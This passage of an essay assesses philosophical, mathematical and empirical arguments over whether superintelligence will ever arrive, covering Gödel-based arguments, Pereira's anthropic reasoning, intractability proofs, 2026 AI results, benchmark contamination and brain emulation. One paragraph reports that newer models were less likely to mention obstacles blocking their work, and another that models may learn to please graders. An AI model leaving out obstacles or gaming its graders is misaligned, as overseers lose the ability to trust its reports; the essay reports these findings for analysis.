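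If the brain copes without an adequate model, then coping doesn't require one, and a machine might also get by with rough guesses and quick corrections. If the brain uses some physical process that no machine could reproduce, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain which process it is and why it can't be copied. They have already accepted that the brain's dynamics would be computable if known.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) reconstructs a related argument from their work. The argument is that no computer can adequately model some complex systems, but people cope with those systems, so their brains aren't computers. Simon objects that this uses "cope" in two senses. If coping means doing as well as an adequate model would allow, people don't cope, since they get caught in the rain and lose money on shares. If it means getting by, a computer might manage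 that with a poor model.

### A prediction from 2019

An earlier version of the argument led to a prediction that can now be checked. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. Their reasons were that dialogue didn't fit any known type of mathematical model, that it was too varied for anyone ever to collect enough training data, and that a machine couldn't learn it from words alone because speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid. By their standard, a conversational machine would have to handle an open-ended variety of topics without the user making special efforts because she was talking to a machine.

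Language models now come very close to that, if they don't already meet it. Even Rapaport, who thinks ChatGPT doesn't understand what it produces, conceded in 2023 that its responses were arguably appropriate to whole conversations. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that full generality is still out of reach, and they now argue that leaked test questions have inflated AI's benchmark scores. But anyone who relied on their argument in 2019 would have expected far less from training on text than it has achieved.

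They still give the sceptic reasons to think that both routes are difficult. Models can fail when the world changes, and the detail that matters in a brain may be hard to measure. But the argument proves impossibility only if all its premises are true, and several are doubtful. If she gives it a 0.1 chance of being sound and would otherwise give "never" a probability of 0.3, the argument should raise that probability only to 0.37.

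### Gödel's theorem

A much older argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules, F, that is rich enough for arithmetic and whose theorems a computer could list. Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true if and only if F doesn't prove it. If F did prove G, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

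The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in 1961. Suppose a machine reproduces all of his mathematical reasoning. The sentences it can prove are then the theorems of some system F, which has its own sentence G. Lucas can see that G is true, but the machine can't prove it, so the machine doesn't reproduce all of his reasoning. He could say the same about any other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no algorithm can capture.

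The standard objection is that Lucas must know that F is consistent before he can see that G is true. Without that knowledge, he can prove only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. F is supposed to describe his entire mathematical mind and might be billions of lines long, so it's hard to see how he could know that it's consistent. Very good mathematicians have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic that he believed to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they were inconsistent.

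The theorem is also about everything F could ever prove, which is an infinite set. A person produces a finite number of sentences in her life, and some program would produce exactly those sentences. Even if no machine could prove its own consistency, a machine could still be far better than any person at running a laboratory or negotiating a treaty.

Chalmers replies that even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers, a superintelligence need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits certain quantum processes. If so, engineers might build an artificial system that exploits them too. Chalmers answers Hubert Dreyfus similarly. Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't work by following explicit symbolic rules, but neural networks don't work that way either.

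If Penrose is right, neither route would work on ordinary computers, and most present AI research can't reach its final goal. To conclude that superintelligence will never arrive, the sceptic would also have to claim that nobody will ever build the other kind of hardware.

### Dualism

She could justify that extra step by denying that the brain is a purely physical mechanism. According to Cartesian dualism, the mind is partly nonphysical and affects what the brain does. If engineers can't build or imitate the nonphysical part, then even a perfect copy of the physical brain won't think like the original, and nothing they add, including quantum hardware, will change that.

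Chalmers considers this the most important remaining form of resistance. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but many versions of it don't help the sceptic. If consciousness is nonphysical and has no effect on behaviour, an emulation without it will still behave as the original would have. The sceptic needs a version on which nonphysical events change what neurons do. In that case, some neurons should fire, or fail to fire, when the physical influences on them would together have produced the opposite. Chalmers sees little evidence for this. He writes that the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical, but he doesn't regard the question as entirely settled while people know so little about the brain and consciousness.

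Even this strong dualism leaves two gaps. First, it might be possible to imitate the nonphysical processes or create them artificially. Parents produce new minds by an ordinary biological process without knowing how to make a soul. Second, software doesn't have to reach an ability the way people do. Chess programs beat every human player, whether or not a grandmaster's mind is physical. Dualism would therefore be a stronger objection to emulation than to software. To rule out both routes, the sceptic would have to show that no purely physical system could do the same work by other means.

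### Understanding and performance

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is probably the best-known argument against thinking machines. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. He follows English instructions for handling the symbols and passes out Chinese answers good enough to keep up a conversation with people outside, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does the same kind of thing, so running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

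A common answer is the systems reply, which Pereira (2017) gives in brief in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. The man is only one part of the room, much as a neuron is only one part of a brain. No single neuron understands anything, and people don't conclude from this that brains understand nothing. Searle was not convinced by this kind of reply, and philosophers still argue about it.

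The sceptic doesn't need to settle that dispute, because Searle assumes from the start that the room answers well. Ned Block makes a similar argument about an imaginary machine that carries on a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of sensible conversations. It would talk like an intelligent person, but most people feel that it wouldn't be intelligent. Both philosophers assume excellent performance and ask what else a mind requires. Chalmers therefore sets their objections aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour. A system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world, whether or not it understood them.

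In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith recognised this difference. They wrote that they were going a step further than Searle, because they denied that anyone could build a machine that holds such a conversation. A sceptic needs a claim like theirs. If she insists only that nothing without understanding counts as an intellect, "superintelligence will never arrive" could be true even if a machine outperformed every scientist and diplomat alive. Whether such a machine had a mind would still matter a great deal for how people should treat it.

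Searle also thought that the brain is a kind of machine, with causal powers that a program lacks. So even on his view, an artificial system with the same powers could understand things.

### The argument from finding ourselves human

Toby Pereira's own argument starts from the Self-Sampling Assumption, which he takes from Bostrom, rather than from a claim about how minds work. The assumption is that a person should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, meaning the beings she could reasonably count herself among. If 95% of people carry one variant of a gene and 5% carry another, someone who hasn't been tested should be 95% confident that she has the common one. Conversely, if she knows which variant she has but not which is common, she should guess that hers is the common one.

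On this assumption it is already surprising to be human, since animals vastly outnumber people and many of them are probably conscious. Pereira responds by sampling moments of experience, each weighted by the size of the mind that has it, so a human moment counts for much more than a mouse's. He compares this to the Earth's surface, where a random point is more likely to be water than land even though there are more countries than oceans. He admits that nobody knows whether human minds are big enough to make up for their small numbers.

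Pereira's argument then has three premises. First, if people create one superintelligence (by Chalmers's demanding definition, AI++), there will be many. Second, if there are many and they are conscious, they will have most of the experiences that ever occur. Third, since we find ourselves human, superintelligences probably don't have most of those experiences. He concludes that people will probably not create superintelligence.

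An example with invented numbers shows how powerful this is. Suppose the sceptic begins with even odds. Suppose also that human minds make up half of all experience, weighted by size, if nobody creates superintelligence, and a thousandth if somebody does. She is then 500 times as likely to find herself human without superintelligence as with it, so her credence in "never" rises from 0.5 to 0.998. That is well above the 0.95 she needs, and she has reached it without learning anything about computers or brains.

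Most critics of reasoning like this object to the sampling assumption, and in particular to the reference class. Pereira uses the widest possible class, all conscious observers in all of space and time. But the sceptic already knows that she isn't a superintelligence, so it isn't obvious why she should reason as if she might have been one. She could just as well choose the class of beings who don't yet know whether anyone will build superintelligence. Superintelligences would know, so they aren't in that class, and she can't infer anything about them from being human.

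Pereira anticipates the objection that minds which don't exist yet can't affect what anyone should expect now, and answers with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century she is in should bet on the later one. This is correct, but in Leslie's example everyone knows that the five thousand will exist. With superintelligence, the question is whether the later minds will ever exist, and the sceptic knows that she lives before any that do.

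A rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, undoes this effect. It holds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. With the numbers above, a future with superintelligence contains 500 times as much weighted experience as a future without it, for the same number of humans. Under the same weighting, the assumption multiplies the odds of superintelligence by 500, and the two effects cancel exactly. This doesn't refute Pereira, because the assumption also has strange consequences, such as favouring crowded universes before any astronomical evidence is considered. But his result depends on a choice between principles that philosophers haven't settled.

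Pereira gives a reason to suspect that some obstacle prevents superintelligence, but he doesn't claim certainty or identify the obstacle. People might destroy themselves first, for example, or the task might be much harder than they think. His conclusion also applies to the universe as a whole, so a few civilisations could build superintelligence as long as most don't. And it depends on superintelligences being conscious. If Searle is right that no digital computer could be conscious, then digital superintelligences would have no experiences, and finding ourselves human would be no evidence against them. A sceptic therefore can't combine the two arguments, because accepting Searle's weakens Pereira's.

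The table lists what each argument would close if it were sound, and the premise that is easiest to doubt.

| Argument | Route it would close if sound | Most doubtful premise |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | Both | To match human intelligence, engineers need a model that predicts the nervous system |
| Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem | Both, but only on ordinary computers | People can know that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent |
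| Cartesian dualism | Emulation, and software only if no physical system can do the same work another way | Nonphysical events change what neurons do |
| Searle and Block on understanding | Neither, if performance is what counts | A system that performs superbly without understanding isn't superintelligent |
| Pereira on finding ourselves human | Both, and every other route, but only as a probability | One should reason as a random sample of all experience, including that of minds that may never exist |

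## Judging whether software can close the gap

The arguments that would rule out both routes at once all have doubtful premises, so a sceptic will probably need a separate case against software. In the formula for "never", this case determines s, her credence that software designed by people never suffices. It has to cover language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, and everything that engineers may ever replace them with.

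Most well-known criticisms of AI are narrower than this. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted them by the kind of limit they would establish. Some critics claim that no computer could produce human-level language, or that any computer would need an impossible amount of time to do it. Others claim that using language isn't a computational process at all. If true, those claims would apply to every program. But Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many criticisms amount to a weaker claim, that language models can't *learn* to produce human-level language from a feasible amount of data.

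Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Guerzhoy takes this as comparing language models to older programs that choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. Such a program can't add two numbers of arbitrary length. If language models had the same defect, that would be a reason to build a different kind of program. Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how the world works. He evidently still thought autonomous machine intelligence was possible, since he titled his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

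### "Not this way" and "no way"

A 2025 survey is easy to misread for the same reason. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), that March. The panel of 24 experienced researchers surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. One question was whether "scaling up" current approaches, with larger models, more data and more computing power, could lead to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly human-level AI. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, reported that 76% thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

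Someone who gave that answer could still expect human-level AI by another method. Suppose she gives scaling a 0.2 chance of ever being enough, and thinks that if it isn't, there is a 0.7 chance that somebody will eventually find a method that is. Her credence that software never gets there is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so she belongs to the 76% but is far from confident that it will never happen. The question about scaling doesn't cover the second probability, and s depends on both.

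The answers are still a good reason not to assume that more computing power will be enough. According to The Decoder, the panel also named specific weaknesses, including poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously, no structured memory of past episodes, and gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. But the respondents were judging the approaches of early 2025, before any of the results of 2026.

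Confident predictions that machines will never do something have a bad record. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls claims that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a professional Go player of the highest rank. Machines have since done both. This record is a little unfair to sceptics, because events can refute a prediction of "never" but can't confirm it. Fox believes that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. As far as anyone knows, people can't do these things either, so neither limit would keep software below the human level.

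### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

A sceptic would ideally have a theorem that rules out even methods nobody has invented. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a computer could therefore reproduce it in principle, but they claim that building such a system by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

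A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input, and intractable otherwise. At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

In the thought experiment, a fictional engineer called Dr. Ingenia has every advantage. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as the work requires, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, present or future. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is now a situation, written as a string of n bits, and b is something a person might do in it. The pairs come from a distribution D. In each situation, some set of behaviours Bₛ counts as human-like, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

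Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 0.4%. The program only has to beat chance by ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than one over a fixed power of n. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success, δ(n), also shrinks no faster than that. According to the theorem, no tractable method can meet even these weak requirements.

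The proof shows that a tractable method would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In this problem, someone can draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. She knows that either some efficient program of size k or less predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and she has to find out which.

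Suppose Ingenia did have a fast learning method. Ingenia could run the method on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh samples. After enough runs, Ingenia would keep the program that did best. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, the perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, there almost certainly isn't one. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

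The proof assumes a version of P ≠ NP, as most such proofs do. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI people build in the short run will be a "decoy", which can look very human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They mainly argue against the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and close, and they define the short run as the next few decades or so. But an intractable problem stays intractable after that, so if the theorem really applied to AI, it would come about as close to "never" as a practical obstacle can.

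### Which data the theorem is about

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that D stands for two different things. In the thought experiment, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof the learning method must also work on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on those samples. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

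If the method has to work on every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message into a string of bits, is designed to have this property.

Guerzhoy also replaces human behaviour in the proof with the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, and every step still holds. The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but a neural network did so successfully in 2012. It would even rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones by their average intensity, a trivial task.

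These tasks are learnable because they have structure. Natural images have regularities, and a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, have a bias that suits photographs. Perhaps nobody will ever find the right bias for general intelligence, but Guerzhoy points out that nobody has proved this.

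Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that human behaviour is nearly as varied as an arbitrary distribution, because people can take in arbitrary beliefs and use them to solve arbitrary new problems. Someone with a pencil and enough patience can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles messages. Guerzhoy replies that people who do this usually write down the intermediate steps, and the algorithm may be much easier to learn if the data include those steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no machine could learn to predict the result, but neither could another person.

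Guerzhoy seems right that the theorem isn't about human behaviour. He also says that he hasn't proved the opposite, that human behaviour is tractable to learn.

Another problem for a sceptic who wants to use the theorem is that Ingenia's program has to act like a person, while a superintelligence doesn't have to. A program that learns mathematics by trying out proofs and keeping the ones that pass an automatic check may become better than any mathematician without coming close to imitating one. Ingenia may use any method, but the goal is always to match human behaviour, which few of the people trying to build superintelligence need to do.

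### Hard in the worst case

In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that a problem about training a network with three artificial neurons, two hidden and one output, is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes the problem as deciding whether any setting of the network's weights correctly classifies every one of a given set of labelled examples. Despite this result, engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights.

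The two facts are compatible because the theorem is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, then for every fast method there are some lists of examples that defeat it, but those lists may never come up in practice. Engineers also don't need the network to classify every example correctly. Similarly, Guerzhoy notes that deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is NP-complete in general but easy when each clause has two terms. So the hardness of the general problem doesn't show that a particular formula is hard.

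*The Mathematics of AI Winters* draws the more modest conclusion that even if a network could represent some ability, training may not find the right weights with realistic resources. This is close to Landgrebe and Smith's point about approximation theorems. The sceptic's point is fair, but we can only find out case by case whether training succeeds, and the results so far have been encouraging for the engineers. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the complexity theory blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the good things that would follow if P equalled NP.

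The theorem about Dr. Ingenia is also a claim about what happens as n grows. It doesn't give the size at which learning becomes hopeless. Van Rooij and colleagues believe that real human situations are well past that size, but they don't prove it.

### Whether the same reasoning would rule out evolution

Any proof that minds are too hard to produce has to allow for the fact that evolution produced some. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, and producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept such an unlikely event. It is easier to deny that producing these creatures was intractable.

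Van Rooij had considered evolution several years earlier in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), written with Rich, Blokpoel and other colleagues. They examined three theories on which people avoid impossibly long calculations because evolution gave them a convenient kind of mind. On one of these theories, the mind is a toolbox of simple rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. They wrote down the problem evolution would have to solve on each theory, proved that all three problems were intractable, and concluded that appealing to evolution only moves the difficulty elsewhere. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* extends the result for toolboxes, showing that finding a good one remains intractable even when one is guaranteed to exist.

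These proofs are good criticisms of theories that use evolution to fill a gap. But evolution did produce minds of some kind, presumably because its designs had to work only in the environments that actually occurred, not in every possible one. Engineers are in the same position, since they need only one design that works in one world.

The sceptic can reasonably answer that intelligent life may be exponentially unlikely, and that people could only find themselves on one of the rare planets where it arose. In that case, our existence is poor evidence that the task is feasible. This would remove an argument against her position, but it wouldn't fix the theorem.

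### What systems did in 2026

No theorem settles the matter, so the best evidence is what software has achieved. Some of the most impressive recent results are in mathematics. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The next day they had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI (October 2026) published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025.

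On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 matrix, both are sums of more than 10¹⁸ products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As matrices grow, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of their size. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture behind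 the theorem about Dr. Ingenia.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI decides what to investigate, which is different from proving a known conjecture, on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding program, the same throughout, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight problems from one field are a small sample, but choosing good experiments is much closer to what people mean by scientific judgment than answering exam questions is.

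Exam scores have also risen quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best system scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The final evidence comes from training. Engineers first train a language model to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The AI evaluation organisation METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Scaling laws, the formulas that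 relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

This counts somewhat against the expectation that progress from current methods would slow down. It doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, because they were asked only about doing more of the same, and the faster fall might come from better methods. But that possibility gives little support to someone who doubts all software, since she must expect the better methods to fail too. A single company's code is also a narrow sample of what people write, and nobody knows how long the faster fall will last.

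### Whether the scores can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument from complex systems would rule out both routes, think this kind of evidence is much weaker than it looks. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. Developers used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, as a standard test of new models, and the best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions had been in their training data.

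A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that its makers tried to keep out of training data. When it came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were longer and harder, so leaked answers can't explain the whole difference.

When researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, some models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects whether a model has already seen test questions. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. All of this fits Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

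Their more general warning, that a good record guarantees little once the world changes, would apply even to an honest test.

This is a strong case against taking scores at face value. Leaked questions and tools may well explain part of the jump from 8% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. But a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is, and the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI's staff looked at problems the model had trouble with. Bad benchmarks also can't prove Landgrebe and Smith's thesis, as they both concede, because a model may still be capable even if the tests used to measure it are flawed.

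### Proofs that nobody could leak

The objection about leaked answers hardly applies to a proof of an open problem. No proof of the local smoothing conjecture existed before October 18 for a model to memorise. A confident style could not have helped the models either, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before.

In a paper dated October 9, nine days before that proof, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on properly renewed tests. They argued that machines can't cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. A proof that settles a conjecture after 35 years is such a sequence. The objection that the model only recombined techniques from its training data may be correct, but human mathematicians also build new proofs largely out of techniques they have learned from others. If recombination can settle problems that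 experts couldn't solve for decades, it is much more powerful than the objection implies.

A better reply is Landgrebe and Smith's point about Go, that success under fixed rules needn't carry over to the open world. With a formal proof, a program can even try millions of steps and find out at once which are valid. Companies also have more reason to announce the problems their models solve than those they don't, so a list of successes doesn't show how often the models succeed.

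The proofs therefore refute the general claim that software can only repeat what it has seen, but they leave open a narrower claim about messy problems in a changing world.

### What is left of the gap

The shortfall is easiest to measure on physical tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Models made for robots can do better on a narrow job. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

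Landgrebe and Smith argue that this kind of practical skill is unconscious, and that suitable training data for it could never exist. The results above suggest that software can learn some of it, although packing parts is only a small part of what a human body can do. It is also unclear how much this matters for superintelligence, which is about intellect, since a physicist who can't move her arms is no worse at physics.

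Reliability may matter more. If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 100-step job right, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will finish the whole job correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. So a system can be impressive at each step and still be too unreliable to work alone. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI-written code often ignores the structure of the larger program, and they cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example. They also say these tools are very effective when people review the output carefully.

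Newer models aren't better in every respect. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that in two tests its new models were less likely than the previous one to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions substantially reduced the problem. A modest improvement at each step, or a second system that catches errors, also greatly improves the result of the whole 100-step job.

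The weaknesses listed with the 2025 survey included learning on the job. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Friday, and after ten years she knows things about her workplace that nobody has written down. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. The model can keep notes and reread them, which helps, but this isn't the same as acquiring a skill. The panel's assessment is more than a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field, but a sceptic could still fairly regard weakness at learning on the job as the most basic difference between present systems and people. To conclude from it that superintelligence will never arrive, the sceptic would need a reason why no future program could keep learning without losing what it already knew. Brains do this, so it is possible for at least some physical systems.

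Her case is probably strongest for work without a checkable answer. A program can practise mathematics against a proof checker and programming against tests, but it has no comparable way to check whether a peace plan is wise or a novel is good. Developers can ask people or other models to grade the work, but the program may then learn to please the graders. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which models acting as judges preferred longer answers and gave too much weight to citations and neat formatting, whether or not the content was right. Grading could get harder as systems improve. If a system became better at strategy than every living strategist, nobody could reliably grade its plans by reading them.

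However, an answer that nobody can check today may be checkable later, once a treaty has held or collapsed, or a company has made money or gone bankrupt. People learn judgment from this slow, ambiguous feedback, as well as from reading and from teachers, and a program could in principle learn from the same sources. TasteVal is a first sign that judgment can improve where the right next step isn't obvious, but researchers could still measure how well the experiments turned out, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it to statesmanship.

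### From some domains to virtually all

Superintelligence has to cover virtually all domains of interest, so a system with a lasting weakness in something as broad as social judgment would not qualify, even if it excelled at mathematics. But the sceptic's argument works only if every kind of software that people ever design keeps that weakness, and "virtually all" allows a few exceptions.

How much success in some domains should change her mind depends on where she expected software to stop. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that software has a permanent ceiling below superintelligence, and thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be at any of ten levels of difficulty. If systems then pass the first six levels, she has to rule out a ceiling at any of those. That leaves 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for a ceiling at one of the other four and 0.5 for no ceiling, so her credence in a ceiling should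 fall to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

If she had always thought that the limit lay in work without checkable answers, she would have expected machines to do well at mathematics, and her credence could stay at 0.5. That position is consistent, but few sceptics have always held it. In 2019, for example, Landgrebe and Smith placed the limit at open-ended conversation. And 0.5 is far below the roughly 0.975 she needs for software if the two routes fail independently. To get there, she would have to be almost certain that at least one of the present shortfalls, or another that nobody has noticed, will persist in every kind of program that anyone ever tries.

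## Judging how far brain emulation has got

A sceptic who has argued that software will never reach superintelligence still has to rule out emulation, whose failure is e in the formula for "never". Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. But researchers can now carry out several steps that were only proposals when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey since then, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may have been slow partly because so few people have tried.

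### What would count as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues keep Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which also has to work the way the brain does. They apply it by grading models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity (how connections change with activity), the detail inside each neuron, neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and time resolution. A "minimal brain emulation" has to meet a set standard on these scales, and "whole brain" means at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the standard is still only a candidate, because how well it predicts the real brain is measured separately. Schons, who led the 2025 project, gives a shorter list of essentials in *Building Brains on a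 Computer* (2026): a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. He writes that no existing model has all of them.

### Recording a living brain

Researchers first record what the neurons do while the brain is alive, both to set the numbers in the model and to check it afterwards. Electrodes can time individual spikes (the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal) to the millisecond, but they pick up only hundreds or a few thousand neurons at once. In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them under a microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this has reached about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but at two frames a second, too slow to tell individual spikes apart. Proteins that respond to voltage are faster. One team used them to follow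 roughly 30,000 neurons at over 200 frames a second, though only in a single young zebrafish. Nobody has yet captured every spike from 90% of any animal's neurons.

Physics partly limits recording in larger brains. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Using the same method in people would require genetic changes to their neurons, which isn't an option at present, so surgeons use electrodes and have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe. By Schons's count, sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would mean 17.2 trillion measurements a second, compared with about two million in the million-neuron mouse recording.

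When researchers fit a model to recordings that are too sparse, many different settings reproduce the same few minutes of activity but give different predictions about everything else. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain, neuron by neuron, in the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small animals how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, then applying the same rules to brains that nobody can record. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". A sceptic's strongest objection is probably that human emulation depends on this approach and nobody has shown that it works.

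### Slicing and imaging

The remaining measurements come from a dead brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A human brain is about 140 millimetres wide, so at 30 nanometres a slice it would yield more than four and a half million slices. Mistakes leave gaps and distortions, and when a fibre runs into a damaged slice, it is hard to tell which fibre continues it on the other side. Since the procedure destroys the brain, researchers can't go back for a measurement they forgot to take.

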